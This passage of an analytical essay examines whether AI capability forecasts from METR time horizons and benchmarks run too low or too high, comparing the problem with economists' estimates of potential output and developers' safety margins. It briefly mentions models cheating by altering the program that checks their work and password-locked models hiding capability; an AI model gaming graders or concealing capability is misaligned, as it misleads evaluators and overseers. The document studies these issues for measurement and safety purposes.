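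Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10-fold. But the estimates in between show that this isn't all due to a change in the speed of progress:

| Published | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
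| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Revised | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimate depends on both the period and the tasks. The seven-month doubling time covers several years of slower growth, and it hardly changed when METR recalculated it in January 2026 with the revised horizons. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated from models since 2024. So the recent estimates do not show a steady acceleration during 2026, though all of them imply much faster growth than the original trend.

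Estimates for short periods also vary a lot. ryan_greenblatt put the 2024 doubling time at about 185 days, while METR had suggested four months.

Giving recent data more weight can help a forecaster notice a change in trend, but it can also make the forecast follow noise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 in case the recent pace continued. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours.

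The 27 hours METR reported in November are much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second. The comparison is rough, because the new tasks are different and may be harder for AI than older tasks that take people just as long. But the measurement that changed her mind was very uncertain, as she noted, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kuang and Mitra found that the European Commission's estimates of potential output after 2008 similarly gave too much weight to the latest data.

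### Revising old horizons

The revised figures in the table date from January 2026, when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, seven of which are in the table. It also removed or corrected tasks that were confusing, badly graded or easy to cheat on.

| Model | First estimate | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
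| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

These changes to the levels also made the trend steeper. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after the first version of GPT-4. Growth between the two implies a doubling every 6.2 months with the original horizons and every 4.9 months with the revised ones.

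METR's revisions are only weak evidence that its first estimates tend to be too low. The estimates for all five newer models rose, but all five models took the same new tasks, and their revised horizons were well within the original 95% intervals. The only revised figure in the table outside its original interval is the 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. It is below that interval's lower bound of 4 minutes, so the clearest error was an overestimate.

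The first estimates may not have been errors. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, in which case the revised horizons measure a slightly different quantity. It considers the new suite better, mainly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, while the old suite had 14. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks to 2.3 times with the new ones.

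In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

### Did progress speed up?

METR's doubling time depends heavily on its tasks, so evidence from other measures is useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

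Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, using only the data up to a certain date. It checked each curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than checking which curve best fits the whole series, because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly.

A single straight line did poorly on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI also checked that the result didn't simply reflect companies releasing models more often. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show exactly how fast progress has become or whether it is still accelerating.

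WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. This agrees with the evidence that the boundary for a given amount of compute moved most in mathematics. METR's November update also found that models were less capable on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff assessed new AI tests designed by models and considered none of them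 useful. A trend fitted to programming tasks may therefore be too low for programming and too high for work that requires judgement.

METR's chart may understate the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian showed that horizons could grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without much gain in ability. The best models left that range around the time reasoning models appeared. Each doubling since then has probably required a larger gain in ability, yet the doublings have come faster.

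The arrival of reasoning models may have shown that earlier estimates of capability were somewhat too low, as well as changing the trend. If earlier models already had abilities that they could use only by working through a problem at length, part of the initial jump in scores came from ability that older tests had missed. But developers also did a lot of additional training to produce reasoning models, and some of it probably taught them new skills. The steeper trend that followed is harder to explain by hidden ability, because testers would have had to uncover more of it with every new model.

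Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forecast based on the earlier period would then be too low again, even though that period already included the first reasoning models. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research, but outsiders can't check that explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

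## What could make the estimates too high?

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model's successes are genuine, and leaked questions or cheating can produce false ones. A larger problem is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can grade, while models do worse on messier work. In one comparison from November 2026, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google, respectively. Much of that gap may exist because the horizons measure different things.

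### Leaked questions

Language models learn from huge collections of text. If these include a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this *contamination*. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, then

score = c + (1 − c) × s

where s is its success rate on the rest. With a fifth of the questions leaked, a model that should score 50% scores 60%, and one that should score 90% scores 92%. A constant leak therefore flatters weak models most and makes progress look slower than it was. Progress looks too fast if each new model has seen more of the answers than the last.

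Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. They compared 90 models' scores on it with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. A model that had memorised AIME answers should do better on AIME than its MATH-500 score would predict. The result was p = 0.15, so if leaks had no effect, chance would still produce an apparent effect at least this large about 15% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5% to call an effect significant.

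This result doesn't rule out inflated scores. Suppose the estimated inflation was 4 percentage points. With p = 0.15 in a two-sided test, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to +9 points, which includes both no inflation and a lot of it. A test this imprecise would also miss a true inflation of 4 points about 70% of the time. It could still make a very large effect, such as 15 points, unlikely.

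The comparison might also miss a leak that affected both sets of questions, because models would do too well on both and their AIME scores could look normal for their MATH-500 scores. Many strong models also score close to 100% on MATH-500, so it is a poor guide to how they should do on harder questions.

Open problems provide better evidence that leaks don't explain the progress in mathematics, because they have no published answers to memorise. According to Todd, AI solved a famous one in September 2026. That is evidence of real ability, though it doesn't show that any particular benchmark score is accurate.

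Contamination may also inflate METR's time horizons. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin matched 35 of the suite's 46 HCAST task families to published ratings of contamination risk. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Witkin concludes that memorised solutions could account for an unknown part of the models' success.

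A model may not have memorised a solution just because it is public. Barry's results without the public tasks give a rough check on how much memorisation matters. Leaving those tasks out reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Even if contamination caused the whole drop, it would have lengthened that model's horizon by a factor of about 1.7, a substantial error but equivalent to only a few months of progress at recent rates.

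### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without leaking any of its questions, by training on thousands of similar ones or by trying several training recipes and keeping the one that scores best. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, calls the result "benchmaxxing", meaning that a model does well on a small, fixed set of examples without a matching gain elsewhere. It describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real improvement, hidden contamination and this kind of optimisation.

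The 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could inflate a model's time horizon. Only six of the tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted took people between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. HCAST also describes its tasks publicly. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests, even if the model became no better at other software work. METR has since added many long tasks, so this training would probably lengthen the horizon less now.

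Some indirect evidence suggests that training for benchmarks matters. Companies had not focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, and it was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had little early data for it.

A model that trains on programming contests and then wins new ones has learned a real skill. Its score correctly describes that skill, but it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of software engineering ability in general.

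Cheating can make the estimates too high, because a model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by altering the program that checks its work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. This should catch most crude cheating, but a trick that neither the software nor the reviewers recognise still counts as a success.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

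Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", as the newsletter Understanding AI puts it. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, because a program can reward each right answer immediately. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take months to tell that the choice was good. So the skills that benchmarks measure are likely to improve faster than the skills they leave out.

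METR's early results suggested such a gap. METR rated its original tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as mistakes that cannot be undone. Witkin points out that none of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Current models would do better, but Witkin argues that this half was the better guide to real engineering.

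In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than people.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings can both be right, since a design may meet a minimum standard without being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A few ratings a year, made by people whose standards may shift, are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

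The philosophical task is also hard to interpret. If the correct scores come from human judges, a model can lose marks for having different standards from the judges as well as for reasoning badly. Human raters with similar training would agree more easily.

But the weakness also appears in tasks without that problem. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The software tasks were too easy for METR to set an upper bound on the model's programming ability, but METR thought the model probably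 could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Automatic grading can also pass work that a person would reject. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and the model's solutions passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none fit to add to the project without changes. Because the sample was so small, the true share of fit solutions could be as high as about 18%, which is still less than half the share that passed the tests.

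### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam checked more directly whether benchmark results carry over to real work by comparing METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. METR had not measured all the models, so he estimated their horizons from Epoch's capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

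Naam also compared the internal figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He concludes that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Documents from both companies support the general point. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its coding agents' performance as uneven. Newsroom America reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research as a whole and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of it.

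Google's conclusion is weaker evidence about ability than it seems, because a company's overall pace can change little even when AI has become very good at some of the work. If AI does half of a project's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the project still takes 55% as long as before, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is far longer than the 12-minute figure, but the two can be consistent if the intern succeeds at long tasks only some of the time, or only with help.

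Estimates of AI capability could be too high if the scores behind them include successes that needed human help. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of AI agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours required human intervention. If agents completed 60% of such tasks with help allowed, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone.

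### Are the horizons comparable?

Naam's ratios depend heavily on the success rate he chose. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. The longest 50% horizon in METR's November report is 27 hours, about ten times that. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a tenfold gap is far smaller than a 133-fold one.

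The 26.7-hour figure also looks too high. METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Part of the 133-fold ratio therefore probably comes from the conversion between the index and METR's scale. A 0.4-unit error in the index changes the horizon more than fourfold under Ho and colleagues' formula. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, which compare each company's figure with its own models, are better evidence.

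Even these ratios may compare outsiders' hours with employees' hours. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. On issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders it hired. OpenAI's definition of a research intern refers to a skilled researcher's time. If its internal task lengths are also based on skilled researchers' time, a task that takes an employee 12 minutes might take an outsider one to three and a half hours.

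Witkin takes the same figures as proof that METR's horizons are inflated. He also objects that METR had times from only about three successful attempts per task and paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work. The small samples are a weakness. The hourly pay is less of one, because METR also paid a bonus for each success, so people could earn more per hour by finishing quickly and moving on to another task. Outsiders' times are a fair standard for an agent that starts without knowing the project, but they are too long for predicting whether it can replace an experienced employee.

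Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment was wrong. Naam lists impossible tasks among his critics' objections. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, and a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on the rest, as in the earlier example. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls to about two and a half minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 2.2 hours. Impossible tasks can therefore account for a tenfold gap at 80% success.

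Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. If that is also true of OpenAI's tasks, the part of the gap that falls between 12 and 30 minutes represents almost no difference in difficulty.

| Possible correction, applied alone | What is left of OpenAI's 33-fold ratio |
|---|---|
| Employees are 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders | 2 to 7 |
| 15% of internal tasks are impossible | About 3 |
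| Tasks of 12 to 30 minutes are equally hard | About 13 |

Together, these corrections would more than remove the gap. They probably don't all apply in full, because METR's code reviews and open-ended tasks also suggest that models do worse on real work. Errors in METR's human times could make the gap look too large or too small, but an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, is too small to explain a 33-fold ratio alone. Most likely, a real gap exists but is much smaller than Naam's figures suggest.

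His comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use. The redactions in METR's assessment leave outsiders little to compare. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### Do people get the most out of models at work?

A low success rate at work may also result from poor elicitation. METR gives a model complete instructions, chooses suitable software for it and checks that it had enough room to work. An employee may type two sentences, leave out what everyone in the office knows, and give up after one poor answer. The coding test that produced no ready-to-use solutions has a similar weakness, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked with a standard scaffold. A prompt stating each project's documentation and style requirements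 might have prevented some of the faults in its solutions.

Part of the difference in Naam's comparison therefore arises because real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, and part because people at work get less out of a model than testers do. Only the first cause suggests that benchmark results overstate what the model could do at work. A company could separate the two causes by rerunning a sample of failed internal tasks with full background, more running time and several attempts. If most still failed, poor elicitation would be an unlikely explanation.

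This defence has a limit. If an agent needs an hour of careful instruction for a task that takes an employee two hours, much of the benefit is gone. Working out what a vague request means is also part of most jobs, so whoever writes a prompt that settles every ambiguity may have already done some of the work.

The measured trend also depends on which tasks employees give the agents. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. An agent whose work was 80% checks and 20% such coding would have an overall success rate of about 68%. If the work were split evenly, the rate would be 52%, even though the agent's ability hadn't changed. According to OpenAI's September post, researchers are handing over increasingly complex tasks. This may be one reason why, as Naam reports, OpenAI's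 internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### Narrow skills and broader claims

Whether any of these problems makes an estimate too high depends on what the estimate is meant to describe. An estimate of a narrow skill, such as solving competition problems, is too high if the score would fall on new problems of the same kind. It would fall if the model had memorised answers, cheated or been lucky. Lenient grading also inflates the estimate if the skill is writing usable code rather than code that passes tests.

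Practice on similar problems, a preference for tasks that computers can grade, and poor results on messy work don't make the narrow estimate too high. They only weaken the case for applying it to broader abilities such as "research" or "software engineering". Slow human times are unusual in that they make the hours on METR's scale too long but don't affect a model's success rates.

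## Where does the comparison with output gaps hold, and where does it fail?

A trend fitted to past test scores lies below the ceiling by the average elicitation gap, just as an HP trend lies below potential output by the average shortfall in output. The two problems differ more in how people can detect and correct the error. Economists can check their estimates against inflation, which has no close counterpart in AI. AI testers can rerun an old model with better elicitation, an experiment that economists can't perform on a past recession.

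No published work seems to compare the two problems at length, so the parallels drawn here are inferences from separate findings in each field.

| | Potential output | Latent capability |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One economy's GDP, quarter after quarter | Many models' scores on many tests |
| Usual cause of a shortfall | Weak spending | Weak elicitation |
| Can the record exceed the ceiling? | Yes, for a while | Only through luck, leaked questions or cheating |
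| Outside signal | Inflation and unemployment | Nothing comparable |
| Can anyone repeat the observation? | No | Yes, if someone has kept the model |
| Can a shortfall lower the ceiling? | Perhaps | Not for a fixed model |

### How the same error arises

Suppose a developer releases one model a year for five years, with latent capabilities of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Each model's score depends on how well testers elicit its capabilities. The table shows three possible sets of scores, with a straight line fitted to each.

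| | Latent capability | Uneven elicitation | Worsening elicitation | Improving elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Model 4 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| Model 5 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 80 |
| Yearly rise of the line | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Forecast for model 6 | 90 | 81 | 65 | 95 |

With uneven elicitation, the scores fall short of the ceiling by alternately 5 and 15 points, averaging 9. The fitted line rises at the right speed but is 9 points too low throughout. The scores lie on both sides of it, as they would if the line were correct. Aiyar and Voigts found the same zero-mean problem in output gaps, where actual output corresponds to the testers' results here.

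If elicitation worsens, the shortfall grows from 0 to 20 points and hides half of the progress. Something like this could happen if testers kept the same token limit for years, because AISI found that newer models gain more from longer running time than older ones do.

When elicitation improves, the shortfall shrinks from 20 points to 0, which accounts for a third of the apparent progress. The scores average 10 points below latent capability, yet the forecast for model 6 is 5 points too high, so scores can understate capability even when forecasts based on them are too high. The forecast is too high because it extrapolates gains from elicitation that end once the shortfall reaches 0. The overestimate for SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026 may have had a similar cause.

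Economies also grow faster than potential output does when they recover. If potential output grows by 2% a year and GDP starts 4% below it, GDP must grow by about 4% a year to catch up in two years. A forecaster who took 4% for the economy's normal growth rate would overestimate output in the third year, when growth should fall back to about 2%.

The example simplifies what AI researchers do, because METR and Epoch AI fit their trends to leading models rather than typical ones. But a leading model's score still depends on how well its testers elicited its capabilities, so these trends describe the best models under ordinary elicitation.

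Errors in the level also matter less, relative to errors in the trend, when growth is fast. CBO expects potential GDP to grow by about 2% a year, so an estimate that is 1% too low is about six months out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, an estimate that is half the true horizon is only 3.6 months out of date. But at that pace, a forecast that assumes a doubling every seven months will be too low by a factor of three within a year.

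### GDP can exceed its ceiling

The argument that estimates of potential output run too low depends on slumps being larger than booms. In the 2022 simulation by Aiyar and Voigts, the true output gap averaged −1.13% around troughs and +0.19% around peaks.

AI researchers don't need to show any such asymmetry, because latent capability is by definition the best a model can do, so every genuine deviation is a shortfall. This makes the direction of the error more certain in AI than in economics, but not its size. False successes weaken this conclusion. If leaked questions and cheating added 4 points to the average score while weak elicitation took away 9, the fitted line would be only 5 points too low. If leaks and cheating added 12 points instead, the line would be 3 points too high.

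Some economists would treat potential output as more like the AI ceiling. Aiyar and Voigts suggest that there are presumably physical limits to how many extra workers can be useful with a given stock of machines, which would keep booms small. They don't rely on this argument, and it would not make potential output a strict maximum, because an economy that can use only a few extra workers can still run above its sustainable level for a while.

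Another difference is that a long recession may lower potential output itself, an effect called hysteresis, whereas a poor test doesn't change what a fixed model can do. Weak elicitation could conceivably make later models less capable, for instance if a developer dropped a promising training method because it tested badly.

### A signal that AI lacks

When an economy runs above its potential, prices tend to rise faster. Nothing similar happens when a model works at its limit. Its scores stop improving, but that also happens when a test is saturated or testers run out of ideas.

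The simulated economy gives a rough idea of how much this missing signal would help. In the deepest tenth of recessions, the HP filter missed 2.7 points of a true gap of 3.3, while the multivariate filter, which also uses inflation and unemployment, missed 0.9 points of a gap of 3.1.

Over the whole simulation, though, both filters underestimated potential output by about half a point. Data on inflation and unemployment helped to show when the economy was in a slump and how deep it was, but did not reduce the average error. So an AI version of the inflation signal might help researchers identify which models testers had elicited unusually badly. The average estimate might still be too low if researchers used the signal in a method that pulls the average deviation towards zero.

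### Old models can take new tests

The main advantage of measuring AI capability over measuring potential GDP is that old models can be stored and retested. Suppose that, in the case of worsening elicitation, testers find a better method in the sixth year and use it on models 1 and 5. Model 1 still scores 40, but model 5 rises from 60 to 80. The testers now know that their estimate for model 5 was too low and that progress was about twice as fast as they had thought.

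When economists revise the output gap for 2007, they have later data and perhaps a better method, but they cannot observe 2007 again, so the revised estimate may be worse than the original. With AI, the same model can be given the same test again, and a higher score, if the success is genuine, proves that the earlier score was below the model's latent capability.

Retesting a stored model on questions written after its training ended also avoids one kind of contamination, because those questions can't have leaked into the training data. Testers who give the model web access would still have to stop it from looking up the answers.

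A retest doesn't show how much further the score could rise, and outsiders can't retest a model its developer has withdrawn. Testers also need to rerun older models, because if they use a better elicitation method only on new ones, the trend will look too steep. METR avoided part of this problem by re-estimating older models' horizons when it revised its tasks.

### Remedies

One remedy is to stop treating deviations from the ceiling as if they could go either way. A statistician could write

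score = ceiling − shortfall + noise

where the shortfall is never negative and the noise averages zero. If some shortfalls are much larger than others, scores will tend to have a longer tail below the fitted line than above it. The length of that tail is evidence of the average shortfall.

Resting the line on the highest scores corrects only the part of the shortfall that varies between models. In the example of uneven elicitation, that line would run from 35 to 75 and be 5 points too low instead of 9. Every model shares the remaining 5-point shortfall, so no pattern in the scores can reveal it.

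Zhang and colleagues estimate a capability boundary using a one-sided method of roughly this kind. Their results also give some support to an assumption economists make about potential output, that the ceiling is smoother than the observed values. Among the base models in their data, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the boundary for fine-tuned models rose with compute much more consistently. Part of this smoothness may come from taking a high quantile of many models' scores, which one low score hardly affects.

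In economics, the corresponding method would draw potential output through the peaks of GDP, as Friedman's plucking model suggests. If output at those peaks was 1% above its sustainable level, the estimate would be 1% too high. Scores inflated by luck or cheating similarly make a line drawn through the best AI results too high.

Aiyar and Voigts favour methods that allow the average output gap to be negative but don't require it. Their example is the approach of Coibion and colleagues, which needs a date when the gap was zero. An AI researcher would similarly need a model whose latent capability is already known. Researchers know the latent capability of password-locked models only because they hid it themselves, so the shortfalls in these models are a poor guide to those in ordinary models.

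Another remedy is to use evidence from outside the series. Aiyar and Voigts advise policymakers to rely more on things they can observe, such as inflation, unemployment and public debt. Some AI developers do something similar when they judge whether their models can automate AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may use information about how much its own research is speeding up, as well as test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the automation threshold as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, provided that the automation of research is a plausible cause and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

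This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, where developers have strong incentives to get the most out of their models. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This argument doesn't apply to hacking or biological weapons, where others may try much harder than the developer's testers. The evidence can also arrive late, because by the time a company can measure a doubling in the pace of progress, the models responsible have been in use for some time.

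The simplest remedy is to add a margin to the estimate. In the 2022 simulation, adding 0.46% to the HP filter's estimate of potential output would remove the average error, but the estimate would still be 2.2 points too low in the deepest tenth of recessions. In the highest tenth of expansions, when the filter already overestimated potential by 0.85 points, the margin would increase the error to 1.3 points.

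A fixed margin has the same weakness in AI. In the case of worsening elicitation, testers who added 10 points to every score would get estimates that were right on average, but 10 points too high for model 1 and 10 points too low for model 5. They would still underestimate the newest model, which usually matters most.

### What a low estimate costs an economy

In the simulated economy, the central bank sets interest rates by a rule based on inflation and the output gap. Aiyar and Voigts compared a bank that knows the true gap with one that relies on an HP estimate. They then ran a similar comparison for a government that raises spending when the estimated gap is negative and cuts it when the gap is positive.

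Policy affects output, and output affects the next estimate of potential, so they couldn't calculate the estimates separately from the simulation. They simulated the economy, filtered its output to estimate potential, put that estimate into the policy rule and ran the simulation again. After about ten rounds, the estimates and the simulated economy were consistent with each other.

They measured the cost of a recession by adding up the output gaps from the recession's lowest point until the true gap closed, giving later quarters less weight. The figures below are percentages of one quarter's potential output, and the estimates use only the data available at the time.

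| Recessions | Interest rates, true gap | Interest rates, estimated gap | Spending, true gap | Spending, estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Deepest half | 17.4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Deepest quarter | 24.1 | 40.7 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| Deepest tenth | 32.0 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 83.6 |

Aiyar and Voigts write that the biased estimates can double the lost output under the interest-rate rule. Their figures show smaller but still large increases of about 70% in deep recessions under that rule, and about a third under the spending rule. In the deepest 25% of recessions, the true gap took about five years to close, but the estimated gap turned positive soon after the lowest point. The central bank therefore raised interest rates while the economy was still weak.

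Better forecasts would hardly have helped. When the bank's filter could use all the later data, the loss in the deepest tenth of recessions fell only from 55.3 to 53.7.

The downward bias may not explain all of the extra loss, because an HP trend moves towards output in any long slump. Even if booms and slumps were equally large, bad policy in slumps would raise the losses in a table like this one. Average output over the whole simulation would better measure the effect of the bias alone. Real central banks also look at much more than an HP filter.

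The direction of the errors matters because errors that are mostly in one direction can reduce output year after year. Earlier studies treated errors in estimates of the output gap as random noise that averages zero. Such errors make the economy more volatile but have little effect on its average output, so those studies found that they did little harm.

Correcting the bias also has a drawback. If output is usually below potential, a government that tries to close the gap will stimulate the economy more often than it restrains it. Aiyar and Voigts warn that the government's debt could then grow without limit.

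The rounds of simulation also show how a low estimate of potential output can sustain itself. It leads to tighter policy, which lowers output and then the next estimate. A weaker version of this loop is possible in AI. Testers who believe that a model is near its limit may stop looking for better ways to elicit its capabilities, and so find no evidence against their belief. The loop is weaker because their belief doesn't make the model less capable, and anyone with access to the model can show that they were wrong.

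### What a low estimate costs in AI

The harm from underestimating a model depends on the decision. A company misses out on some savings if it wrongly concludes that a model can't handle its customer service, but a developer may release a model without enough protection after wrongly concluding that the model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon.

A developer can add safeguards later to a model that runs on its own servers, but can't reliably do so once people have downloaded it. Users may then keep improving their elicitation for years, so the relevant ceiling depends on methods that don't exist when the developer tests the model. Overestimating a model's capability also causes problems, including delayed releases and safeguards that block legitimate work.

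Suppose the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. The safeguards are then worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. A developer that is 95% sure its model is not dangerous would therefore still be right to use them.

The two fields need rather different things from their estimates. A central bank risks inflation if it overestimates potential output and unemployment if it underestimates it, so it mostly wants an unbiased estimate. Someone deciding on safeguards against a catastrophe also needs to know how high the ceiling on AI capability could plausibly be.

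Zhang and colleagues describe the main use of their boundary as a conservative map from compute to performance, but what counts as conservative depends on how the estimate is used. A developer with a target to meet needs a level that the model will probably reach, while a safety assessor worried about misuse needs one that it probably can't exceed. A boundary that is a little too low is therefore cautious for the developer but could lead the assessor to underestimate what the model can do.

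### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

The leading developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI also applies safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out.

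In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The approach reverses the usual burden of proof, which makes sense when tests give only a lower bound. But OpenAI also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and a lower bound can't do that alone. A strict reading of "cannot rule out" would cover almost every model, so the protection depends on how much doubt OpenAI considers enough. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement that also draws on expert testing and outside evaluations.

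Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels it considers critical, so that it has warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company tries to test models with suitable scaffolds and enough running time, and says it must be conservative because others may put significantly more effort into elicitation.

An alert threshold has to allow for the elicitation gap as well as for progress between tests. Suppose the critical level is 80 and the five models in the example arrive a year apart. Capability rises by 10 a year, so an alert at 70 should give a year's warning. But elicitation is uneven, so no score reaches 70 until model 5, whose latent capability is already 80. An alert at 55 also allows for scores up to 15 points below latent capability, and model 3 sets it off two years before the critical level. The drawback is that precautions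 start a year earlier than they would if the developer knew the true capability.

If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but the judgement can be wrong because of the same weak elicitation that the buffer was meant to cover.

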